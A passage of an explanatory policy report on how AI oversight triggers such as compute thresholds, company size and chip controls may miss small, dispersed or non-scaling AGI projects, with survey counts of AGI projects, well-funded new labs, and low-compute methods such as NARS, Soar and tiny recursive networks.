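# Oversight of small, dispersed and unconventional AGI projects

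## What AI oversight rules measure and which projects they may miss

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, as people can. Narrow AI handles one kind of task. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) gives the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do little else. A general system need not be very clever, but most people who use the term mean a system at least about as capable as a person.

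The best-known attempts to build AGI come from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models or ones close to them. These companies rely on very large training runs and huge numbers of chips, and governments have written most of their rules for advanced AI with this in mind. A typical rule applies once a training run exceeds a certain size, a company's revenue exceeds a certain amount, or someone buys or exports enough powerful chips. People outside the frontier labs are also trying to build AGI. Some have very little money, some work together across many countries, and some use methods that need no large training run. Whether a rule applies to them depends mostly on what it measures.

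### Small, dispersed and non-scaling projects

A small project has about 15 or fewer full-time staff and little money for computing. One example is NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), a program that draws conclusions from incomplete knowledge and revises them as evidence comes in. Pei Wang of Temple University has worked on it for decades, mostly with students and a few collaborators.

A dispersed project has its people, legal bodies or computers spread across several countries or among many independent participants. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a language model that participants trained together over ordinary internet links. Anyone could join or leave the run without permission. Software checked each participant's contribution and rewarded the useful ones. The machines exchanged heavily compressed updates only occasionally, because ordinary links cannot carry the constant traffic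 that flows inside a data center. On standard tests, the model was broadly competitive with models of similar size trained in one place. It is far from AGI, but it shows that a group with no fixed membership can train a model of moderate size.

A non-scaling project aims to reach AGI through a different design rather than ever larger training runs. For example, Soar, a program that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, stores knowledge as if-then rules and chooses each step by matching the rules against the current situation. When the rules don't determine the next step, Soar works through the choice as a separate problem and saves the result as a new rule. It can run on an ordinary computer.

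These descriptions overlap. NARS is both small and non-scaling. OpenCog, another project in the survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues, has an unconventional design and open-source contributors in several countries.

A project with few staff can still have a lot of money. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group that advised the state, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may all be relatively small by head count. A dozen researchers with a rich backer can rent as much computing as a mid-sized company. Such a team is not a small project in the sense used here, and a rule based on computing would cover it as readily as any other developer.

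### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-center chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

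For the neural networks behind language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

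Training a model with 72 billion parameters, the size of Covenant-72B, on one trillion tokens would require C = 6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹², or about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP. About 2,300 A100 chips could do this in a week at full rated speed. Real training runs reach only part of that speed, so the developers would need more chips or more time.

The estimate has limits even for language models. In designs where each token passes through only part of the network, N should count only the parameters in use. Developers also improve a model after the main training run, and Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such work can add as much ability as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. In 2024 they nonetheless advised regulators to count only the main run, partly because the later stages then usually used around 1% of the total compute. That advice looks weaker now that developers put far more compute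 into those stages.

The formula can't be applied to NARS or Soar because neither has parameters and training tokens in the relevant sense. Soar also learns while it runs, so there is no point at which training ends and a total could be recorded. An official could still count the operations Soar's computers perform, but the figure would be tiny and almost useless for judging what the program can do.

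### What the rules do and what sets them off

Three kinds of rule are common. The first is licensing, under which a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a system. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a scheme in which only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. The second, lighter kind is reporting, which lets the developer go ahead but requires it to tell the government or the public certain things, such as its safety plans, its test results or any serious accident. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group ARI, counts three US states that have enacted laws requiring safety frameworks from frontier developers.

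Export controls apply to sellers: a chip company needs its government's permission to ship certain products to certain countries or buyers. These controls can keep chips from a developer that never deals with a regulator. Governments can also combine them with oversight of developers, for instance by allowing only developers who accept oversight to buy the newest hardware.

Each of these rules needs a trigger, meaning a fact that makes it apply. There are five main ones.

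| Trigger | What an official checks | When the answer is available | A project that could fall outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train the model | Before training, as an estimate | A non-scaling project that needs little computing |
| Company size | Revenue or staff | At any time, from company records | A rich start-up with few staff and no sales |
| Market or territory | Where the developer is based or offers its system | Often only at release | A dispersed project with no legal home, or a system its makers keep to themselves |
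| Hardware | Chips sold, exported or rented | At the sale or rental | A project that runs on ordinary computers |
| Capability | What the system can do | Once there is a system to test | A project that nobody has thought to test |

A rule can require less of developers who learn late that it applies to them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the example of a developer who learns this only after release, when it is too late to require good practice in choosing training data. Developers can tell earlier whether they will cross a threshold for training compute than one for capability, although capability is much closer to what people are worried about. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore treats the two as tools for different jobs, and calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy" for risk that is at least easy to measure.

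Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier statutes should cover large developers as organizations, not particular models or uses. Under this approach, regulators would not have to reclassify models with every release, but the rules would exclude small projects from the start.

Frontier labs are also discussing limits of their own. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each lab would commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), gave the company's own figures and listed the measure's drawbacks. Such a commitment would bind only the labs that make it, and pretraining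 loss doesn't apply to systems that aren't language models.

Lawmakers can also combine triggers. Each added condition narrows the group of developers covered if they must meet all the conditions, and widens it if meeting any one is enough. California's SB 53, for example, applies its heaviest duties only to developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue test (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

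### Why lawmakers aimed at large labs

Language models improve fairly predictably as training compute grows, a pattern known as scaling laws. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains how this helped regulators. Building a better model required scarce chips and a lot of electricity, so officials could trace those resources to the companies using them. They could also roughly predict how capable the next model would be.

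In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the general case for governing AI through computing power by comparing it with the data, algorithms and talent a developer also needs. Data and algorithms are easy to copy. Governments can't withdraw a method once it has been published, and the paper cites the United States' failed attempt to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Talent is hard to measure, and government attempts to control it soon raise civil liberties concerns. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them. Their owner can cut off a user's access, and two people can't use the same capacity at once.

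Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the biggest data centers cover several football fields. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A government that wanted to know who could train a frontier model therefore had few places to check.

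Sastry and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the argument. An owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial site. Finding the building would not reveal what its computers are doing. Training spread over many sites would also be harder to detect. In 2024 such training was mostly a future concern, but Covenant-72B has since been trained this way, though its size is still well below the frontier.

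Cost gave lawmakers another reason. Heim and Koessler note that training compute rises with spending, so a high threshold puts the burden on developers who can afford it. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, puts the cost of the most compute-intensive models at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. It lists the automatic exemption of smaller developers as an advantage because it protects competition. Few university groups can spend that much, so a high threshold also exempts most academic research. Sastry and colleagues go further and advise governments to exclude small-scale computing from these controls, partly to protect privacy.

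*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a separate legal category for the most advanced systems as one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government have mostly agreed. Even Fitzgerald and colleagues, who searched for every AGI project they could find, suggested that policymakers might do best to focus on the larger ones.

### Exemptions and blind spots

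Oversight rules leave out some projects on purpose, through exemptions. They miss others through blind spots, either because a rule measures the wrong thing or because nobody in authority knows the project exists.

US workplace rules exempt the smallest businesses from some injury record-keeping because the government decided the paperwork was not worth it, even though small firms have accidents too. California's legislature made a similar judgment about AI in SB 53. It wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but conceded in the same list of findings that models from such companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

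*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that a staff threshold for AI developers could "inadvertently ignore key players" while covering huge firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. Its example of a small developer with great influence is the Chinese company DeepSeek. Rules can also miss projects when companies decide for themselves whether they are covered. The report cites an earlier AI rule in New York that worked this way, and warns that such a rule may fail because so few companies report anything.

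An intended exemption and a blind spot can be hard to tell apart from outside, because the project goes unregulated either way. NARS falls below any compute threshold that lawmakers have seriously considered. For now, the exemption is working as intended, since a university group with modest computers is the kind of developer lawmakers meant to spare. But if the group made a breakthrough and its program became dangerous without using more compute, the same exemption would become a blind spot. A fair test is whether lawmakers would still want to exempt the project if they knew what it could do.

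Exemptions and blind spots also need different remedies. A legislature can end an exemption by changing the threshold it set, but this does little for a blind spot. If a compute threshold were cut to a tenth of its old level, Soar on a laptop would still be far below it, and officials would still have nobody to contact about a training run with no company behind it.

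## How many AGI projects exist and how they have been counted

The only systematic counts of AGI projects appear to be two surveys from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a US think tank. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) identified 45 active projects. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues widened the search and identified 72 in 37 countries. No comparable count seems to have followed, and GCRI's *Artificial Intelligence* page still features the 2020 survey.

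Earlier surveys had compared the technical designs of a few noteworthy projects. GCRI's researchers tried to list every project in the world and record facts useful to policymakers, such as each project's country, host institution, size and attention to safety. To explain why the number of projects matters, Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a game-theory model in which the danger grows as more teams race to build AGI first, because each team has more to gain by skimping on safety.

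### How the surveys found projects

Both surveys used only published information. The researchers read the proceedings of the AGI conferences, the field's main journal and the earlier technical surveys, and searched Google, Google Scholar and LinkedIn by keyword. In 2020 they added Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They also followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey.

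The wider search explains most of the increase from 45 projects to 72. Of the 72 projects, 33 had appeared in the first survey and 39 were new. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 14 of the new ones through Crunchbase, 11 through GitHub and one through readers. With only the old methods, they would have found 13 new projects and reached a total of 46, one more than in 2017.

The second survey found that 24 of its new entries had already existed in 2017. It also identified one project that had existed then but had since stopped, so the true total for 2017 was at least 70. Between the two surveys, 13 of those 70 projects became inactive and 15 others started. The number of projects had barely grown, and the first survey had missed more than a third of those that existed in 2017.

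A project counted as active if it had shown any public activity in the previous three years, such as a paper, a blog post or an update to its website. It did not have to show technical progress, since the work might be private. This test was generous enough that a project that announced its closure in 2019 still counted as active in 2020. AGI Brain, which Mohammadreza Alidoust founded in Iran in 2009, qualified based only on activity from 2018 and 2019.

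The researchers left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless those groups explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. Of the researchers' choices, this one matters most today, because developers use deep learning to build language models. There were too many such groups to assess individually, and they would have far outnumbered the other projects on the list. Experts also disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. People who called their work AGI research often saw themselves as a separate field. Pei Wang, who leads NARS, writes in Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* that the community has no common objective or technology but differs recognizably from mainstream AI.

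The survey's inclusion rule kept OpenAI and DeepMind because both stated AGI as their aim. The rule made sense in 2020, but it looks odd now that the most general systems built so far are deep-learning models. The survey covers unconventional projects better than it covers everyone whose work might lead to AGI.

Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded another 39 groups, separate from the 39 new entries on the main list, that said they worked on AGI but showed little sign of doing so. Most were small companies whose Crunchbase or GitHub profiles used words like "superintelligence". Some may have wanted attention, and others may have been doing real work without publicizing it. If all 39 were genuine, the total for 2020 would be 111 instead of 72.

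### What the 2020 survey found

Roughly three-quarters of the projects on the list were small in the sense used here. Thirty had about five or fewer full-time staff, and another 23 had between five and 15. Thirteen were medium-sized, with 15 to 30 people. Microsoft's AI research group and Vicarious, a company in San Francisco, were medium-large, with 30 to 50. The four large projects were OpenAI, DeepMind and two brain-simulation efforts based in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project.

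Fitzgerald and colleagues measured project size mainly by head count, but also considered funding, publications, part-time staff and outside collaborators. The projects ranged from what looked like one person's part-time hobby to teams of more than 100 people with a great deal of money and computing power.

Private companies hosted 39 of the projects, universities 15, nonprofits six, publicly traded companies six and governments three. Four projects were counted in two of these categories. The remaining seven had no institution behind them. Some of these had only a GitHub page, so an official trying to contact them would have little more than a username.

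The survey also gives a rough count of dispersed projects, with 20 operating in more than one country. The Human Brain Project had members in 19 countries, while SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI services, and Nigel, an Oregon company's project, each had a presence in seven. The United States was the lead country for 32 projects, China for five and the United Kingdom for four. Six projects operated in both the United States and China.

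Twenty is probably an undercount because the researchers counted only partners that a project formally recognized. ACT-R, a model of human thinking developed at Carnegie Mellon University, listed 110 collaborating institutions in 19 countries. Many of those collaborators had moved on, and the researchers could not confirm that any partnership was still active, so they recorded ACT-R as purely American.

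Open code makes it even harder to know where AGI work is happening. Thirty-three projects had put at least some of their AGI code online for anyone to download, and five more would supply it on request. A programmer in a country absent from the survey could now be building on that code. Fitzgerald and colleagues did not try to trace such people, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so reliably.

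On safety, they rated 18 projects as active, 12 as moderate and four as dismissive, and could not establish a position for the other 38. A project had to make some dedicated effort on AGI safety to be rated active, but only had to acknowledge the issue to be rated moderate. AGi3, a company in Los Angeles, was rated moderate because its founder had mentioned "risks and dangers" in an interview. Some of the 38 unknowns may have worked on safety without writing about it, but a regulator looking for safety plans in 2020 would have found nothing for more than half the projects.

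Some of the 72 projects were related. Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, which used OpenCog's technology. A NARS researcher had started his own variant, ANSNA, which has a separate entry. Two more projects shared a parent institution, the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Counting related projects as one would give a smaller total.

### How visibility depends on size

The second survey looked back at 2017, so it can be used to check the first. The table compares the projects now known to have been active in 2017 with those Baum found at the time, using the 2020 survey's size categories for both.

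| Size | Full-time staff (approximate) | Known to have been active in 2017 | Found in the first survey | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 or fewer | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| Small-medium | 5 to 15 | 21 | 12 | 57% |
| Medium | 15 to 30 | 15 | 14 | 93% |
| Medium-large | 30 to 50 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Large | 50 or more | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| All | | 70 | 45 | 64% |

Baum found 20 of the 21 projects with more than about 15 staff, missing only Graphen, a private company. He found 25 of the 49 smaller projects. Large projects are probably easier to find because they publish papers, hire people and attract reporters, while a hobbyist may leave only a page of code.

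These shares overstate the first survey's coverage because they leave out any project that both surveys missed, and such projects are likely to be small. The first survey therefore probably found fewer than half of the small projects that existed in 2017.

If the 2020 search missed projects of each size at the same rate as the 2017 search, the 30 small projects it found would imply a true number of about 65, the 23 small-medium ones about 40 and the 13 medium ones about 14. Adding the six larger projects gives a rough total of 125. The real number could be lower, because the 2020 search covered Crunchbase and GitHub and so should have missed fewer projects. It could also be higher, because the 2017 rates understate how many projects were missed. The calculation is useful only for showing that nearly all the uncertainty is about how many of the smallest projects exist.

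The researchers also searched mainly in English, so they were likely to miss a small group that published only in Chinese, Russian or Portuguese. A large group would probably have drawn some coverage in English.

### Projects that nobody could have found

Six of the projects active in 2017 had no public presence that year. Fitzgerald and colleagues discovered them through the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. The projects' websites first appeared after 2017, but the sites or other records gave an earlier starting date. Some teams may have kept quiet on purpose while they developed a product ("stealth mode"), and others may just have been slow to put up a website.

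From this the researchers estimated that about six more projects were active but not yet visible in 2020. They reasoned that if one survey had missed six projects, the next may have missed a similar number.

The estimate of six is better read as a minimum. The method can detect a hidden project only if the project later goes public and a new search finds it. It would miss a team that gave up before launching a website or one that stayed secret for good. The estimate also assumes that projects were as likely to hide in 2020 as in 2017, and there is no evidence either way.

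The hidden projects also complicate the comparison between the two years. The 2017 count of 70 includes the six that became known only later, while the 2020 count of 72 can't include any that were still hidden. The number of projects publicly visible at the time grew from 64 to 72, which is still modest growth but more than the increase from 70 to 72.

Secret government work would be even harder to find. Nine projects in the 2020 survey had military connections, mostly grants for basic research. The researchers saw no sign that any military was pursuing AGI as a major strategic goal, but said such a program would probably be classified.

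### What has become of the surveyed projects

Of the four large projects, OpenAI and DeepMind have become two of the leading frontier labs. The two in Lausanne, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, ended in 2023 and 2024 respectively. Only the projects that pursued ever larger training runs have survived, but four cases are too few to prove much.

Much less is known about what happened to the small projects, because nobody has published a systematic check. *AGI Projects Survey*, an informal online list, describes SingularityNET as a working network with an early marketplace for AI services, and mentions plans to connect it to a newer version of OpenCog. This is weak evidence, and there is even less for most of the other small projects.

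Of the 70 projects active in 2017, 57 were still active in 2020, a survival rate of 81% over three years. At that rate, about 48 of the 72 projects active in 2020 would remain in 2026. The real figure could be lower, partly because academic projects often depend on one professor. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that these projects tended to stop when their leaders retired or changed jobs, and warned that some of the remaining leaders were close to retirement. The success of language models since then may have drawn people away from other designs, or it may have brought new money and volunteers to projects with "AGI" in their names.

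### New labs with few staff and a lot of money

Start-ups that investors call "neolabs" hardly existed in 2020 but have since become common. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, uses the term for start-ups that pursue long-term technical breakthroughs and typically have founders from leading AI companies or universities. It counts more than 40 neolabs, which together raised $40 billion over three years, an average of up to about $1 billion each.

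The most striking example is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, founded in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Fortune (2024) reported that they based it in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv and promised that management overhead and "product cycles" would not distract them. SSI describes itself in NVIDIA's announcement of their partnership as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

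By late November 2026, SSI had raised about $8 billion and employed roughly 50 people, according to *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by the forecasting company FutureSearch. That is around $160 million per employee. The money came in three rounds: $1 billion in September 2024, $2 billion in April 2025 and $5 billion from Nvidia in July 2026.

The last figure is the least certain. When the deal was announced, Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* that neither company had disclosed the amount. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) also puts Nvidia's share at about $5 billion, but gives a total of $7 billion and a staff of more than 50. SiliconANGLE (2026), using data from the research firm PitchBook, reported more than $7 billion raised and a valuation of $32 billion, which dates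 from the 2025 round.

FutureSearch found in mid-November that SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration in its first 29 months. One of SSI's investors had said that a model would appear in August, but none did. FutureSearch's forecasters give a 40% chance that the company will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

With about 50 staff and billions of dollars, SSI would rank as medium-large or large in GCRI's survey. In July, the company said that its research was now "worth scaling" and that Nvidia's money would increase its computing power tenfold within a year. SSI is dispersed only in that it has offices in two countries. Unlike older labs, it has no revenue, which matters for any rule based on a company's sales.

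SSI is easy to find for anyone counting AGI projects, because an investment of that size makes the news, but it is harder to find out what SSI is building. In the surveys, visibility meant whether a project could be found at all. That is mostly what matters for small projects, but a well-funded lab can be well known and still disclose almost nothing about its work.

Other new labs have raised similar sums in a single round. Ineffable Intelligence, founded in the United Kingdom by David Silver, formerly of DeepMind, raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to FutureSearch. AMI Labs, founded in France by Yann LeCun, raised $1.03 billion. Reflection AI, an American company that plans to make its models openly available, raised $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to PitchBook.

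These companies use different methods. FutureSearch notes that AMI is betting against large language models, while Ineffable has said little about its plans. AMI may therefore be pursuing an unconventional design, but unlike NARS or Soar, it has a billion dollars and can test new ideas on a large cluster.

A list of labs without products can go out of date within months, because some neolabs release one fairly quickly. For example, Thinking Machines, the American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model for broad use in July 2026 (Ghaffary, 2026, *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*).

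### What the counts say about today's total

Nobody knows how many AGI projects exist in 2026. The figure of 72 was a lower bound for one year, as Fitzgerald and colleagues said. Writers who cite it as the current number are relying on searches that ended in 2020, before Anthropic, xAI or any of the neolabs named above existed.

Adding Radical's 40 neolabs to GCRI's 72 projects would not give a reliable total, because the two lists count different things. GCRI looked for groups trying to build AGI, whatever their resources. Radical looked for well-funded start-ups founded by researchers, not all of which are trying to build AGI, and its method would miss a retired programmer with a GitHub page. Some of GCRI's projects have also closed, and nobody knows how many small projects have replaced them.

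A new survey would first have to define an AGI project. In 2020 the researchers could include deep-learning groups that named AGI as their goal and still keep the list short. The same rule would cover far more companies today, including more that use the term mainly for publicity. The 39 doubtful cases of 2020 show how hard it is for outsiders to tell those companies from the rest.

There were dozens of small projects in 2020. Even if many have since ended, there are probably still dozens, and possibly hundreds. A list of the large and well-funded labs is likely to be nearly complete, since Baum missed none of the largest projects even with his narrower search. But an official who relied on the same kind of public search should expect to miss a large share of the small projects, perhaps half.

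None of these figures measures how close a project is to AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues used size as a proxy for capability but said this could be misleading. They thought the larger projects might well be doing most of the work on AGI, but did not rule out that a small, underfunded group could reach it first by luck.

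## Whether a project could reach AGI without large-scale training

A poorly funded group could probably build AGI only with a method that needs far less computing than a frontier language model does. Researchers have been looking for such methods since long before language models existed. Some of their programs do particular things well with little computing, but none yet handles nearly as wide a range of tasks as frontier models do.

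### Cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture is a general-purpose program made of fixed parts, such as several kinds of memory, a way of reasoning and a way of choosing actions. The designers supply the structure, and the program fills it with knowledge as it works. This takes little computing because the program adds or changes a few facts or rules at a time, while training a neural network repeatedly adjusts all its parameters.

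Soar has one of the longest records. In a 1997 US military exercise, a version called TacAir-Soar flew simulated combat aircraft using thousands of rules that programmers had written. John Laird's group later built a Soar agent that learned dozens of simple games and puzzles from instructions in restricted English. Both programs relied on people for their knowledge. Soar can also save new rules as it runs, which make it faster at familiar problems but don't give it new facts about the world.

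NARS, Pei Wang's reasoning program, attaches two numbers to every belief:

frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + k)

Here w is the amount of evidence, w⁺ is the part of it that supports the belief, and k is a constant, usually 1. After ten ravens, nine of them black, the belief "ravens are black" has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. After 100 ravens, 90 of them black, the frequency is still 0.9 but the confidence is 0.99. Uncertainty carries over into conclusions. If "ravens are birds" and "birds fly" each have a frequency and a confidence of 0.9, NARS derives "ravens fly" with a frequency of 0.81 and a confidence of only 0.66.

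Patrick Hammer and Tony Lofthouse built a practical version, OpenNARS for Applications. It learned to play simple video games such as Pong while running, and they worked with engineers at Cisco to use it to flag unusual events in street camera footage. These results are respectable for a program that needs so little computing power. But ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, can also handle games like these.

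OpenCog Hyperon, the successor to Ben Goertzel's OpenCog, stores facts, goals and procedures in one large graph. Its programs can rewrite any part of the graph, including their own code. Logical reasoning, evolutionary search and neural networks all work on the same graph, and Goertzel is betting that when one method gets stuck, another will help. Since releasing an early version in 2024, the developers have mostly produced software tools and small demonstrations, so the idea remains largely untested.

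### Brain-inspired learning and active inference

Numenta, a California company that Jeff Hawkins co-founded in 2005, took its ideas from the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Hawkins thinks the neocortex is made of many thousands of similar columns, each of which learns its own models of whole objects. Each column tracks what its sensor detects and where on the object the sensor is, and the columns then reach an answer by something like a vote.

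The Thousand Brains Project, a nonprofit that grew out of Numenta, has turned this theory into a program called Monty. In 2025 Niels Leadholm and colleagues at the project tested Monty on 77 household objects in simulation. It learned them with little data and far less computing than a standard vision network, and could learn new objects without forgetting old ones. Recognizing objects from any angle is still far from planning or using language, and nobody has shown that the same columns can do either.

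Active inference comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. An agent keeps a model of how hidden states of the world, s, produce its observations, o. It also keeps a working guess, q(s), about those hidden states, and tries to lower a quantity called free energy:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

E_q means the average over the agent's guess. F is never less than −ln p(o), which measures how surprising the observations are under the model. The agent can lower F by improving its guess. To choose actions, it estimates its expected future free energy. This favors actions that would lead to outcomes it prefers and actions that would teach it something.

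The best-known recent result comes from the company VERSES, where Conor Heins and colleagues presented AXIOM in 2025. AXIOM learned ten simple arcade-style games within 10,000 moves each, and it beat strong reinforcement-learning systems given the same number of moves on most of them. However, VERSES designed the games itself, and AXIOM has a built-in assumption that the world consists of objects that move and collide. That assumption suits arcade games very well but would help much less with a subject like tax law.

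### Very small recursive networks

In 2025, two tiny neural networks drew far more attention than any of these designs because they did well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles on which language models had struggled. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1.

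Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence, a start-up in Singapore, built the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has 27 million parameters in two linked networks, one of which updates slowly and the other quickly. They trained it only on about 1,000 puzzles and many altered copies of each, which they made by rotating the grids or swapping colors.

A few months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung simplified the idea in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has a single two-layer network and 7 million parameters. The model stores a draft answer and working notes. It updates the notes six times, then the answer, and repeats this cycle until it has done it three times before checking the answer. That amounts to 42 layers of processing from two layers of parameters, and the process can repeat up to 16 times. Training took about three days on four H100 chips, which would be only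 about 10²¹ FLOP even at full rated speed.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1, developer's figure | ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's test | ARC-AGI-2, developer's figure | ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 40% | 32% | 5% | 2% |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 40% | 8% | 6% |

ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, examined what had produced HRM's score. Replacing the two-speed design with an ordinary network of similar size lowered the score by only about five percentage points. Repeatedly refining the answer mattered much more, and one extra round added 13 points. Altered copies of the puzzles also helped, though 300 copies of each did nearly as well as 1,000.

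ARC Prize also trained HRM only on the example pairs from the puzzles it would be tested on. It still scored 31%, compared with 41% when it also trained on other puzzles. Most of its score therefore came from learning the test puzzles themselves rather than from other puzzles. HRM identifies each puzzle by a label learned in training, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without more training, whereas a person can start after looking at the examples.

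When these models appeared, they compared well with far larger ones. OpenAI's o3 had scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, below TRM's later score. In November 2026 ARC Prize reported a score of 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which can also write software and answer questions about medicine. TRM remains impressive for its size, but large models overtook it within about a year, and nobody has extended it to such varied tasks.

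### Byrnes's case for a small team

Steven Byrnes's 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* is the best-known recent argument that a small team could reach AGI. Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AI safety at the Astera Institute, defends a version of an old scenario in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or months.

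Byrnes argues that because people invented farming, writing and science without an earlier civilization to copy, the human brain must use a learning method that can do such things. He thinks the core of this method is fairly simple and lies in the cortex. One objection is that a newborn's brain already contains the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and a builder might have to reproduce much of that too. Byrnes thinks most of what is inborn lies in older parts of the brain, which supply drives such as hunger and curiosity, and he doesn't think a capable system would need a close copy of those parts.

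Byrnes also expects language models to stall before they become truly dangerous. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Shapira says Byrnes thinks the threat will come from "brain-like AGI" that uses actor-critic reinforcement learning. In such a system, one part chooses actions while another predicts how well things will turn out, and both learn from the errors in the predictions. Byrnes thinks language models get most of their ability from imitating what people have written, while a brain can work things out for itself.

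So far, the evidence has gone against this part of the argument. Frontier models have improved quickly since he wrote, including in areas where the training relied on trial and error rather than imitation. Some critics agree that language models lack something important but expect developers to add it to an existing model, which would give the large labs a head start because they own the best models.

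Byrnes also argues, in an earlier essay called *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, that the brain's computation is a good upper bound on what a human-level system needs to run. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so 30 years of learning at that rate would take roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred A100 chips could do that in about a year at full speed.

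A small team with a generous backer may be able to afford that, but it pays for only one successful run of a method that already works. The team would first have to find the method, probably through many failed runs. Early versions of a technology also tend to be inefficient, so the first human-level system might need one of the world's largest clusters even if a later version fits on a single chip. Byrnes himself cites a forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, in which the requirement is orders of magnitude above his own figure.

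Finally, Byrnes expects very little warning. A system that learns by working things out, without human text to imitate, may look useless until it nearly works. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, and fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years.

Critics reply that if such a powerful method existed, someone would probably have found it, and that very valuable technologies rarely appear all at once. Weak early versions usually make some money and attract competitors. There are exceptions, such as wheeled suitcases, which people could have made long before they did. Still, the prediction of a sudden arrival depends heavily on the figure of 0 to 30 person-years, which is a guess not based on any measurement.

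Even if every premise is right, a large lab could use the same method. It could hire neuroscientists, run more experiments and copy anything a small group published. For a small team to reach AGI first, the large labs would have to stay so committed to language models that they overlooked the method. That is possible, but neolabs such as AMI already have plenty of money to spend on other designs.

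### Methods that pay off only with more computing

A small team might instead improve the methods behind language models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) examines which improvements would help a developer with little computing power. It calls an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent if it helps large models a lot but does little for small ones or even harms them.

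They measure the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain:

CEG = C_b / C_e

C_b is the compute the old method needs to reach a certain performance, and C_e is the compute the improved method needs to match it. A gain of 2 means that the improved method needs half as much compute. The researchers estimated gains from published results, then trained small language models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters to test some of the methods.

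| Method | Type | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
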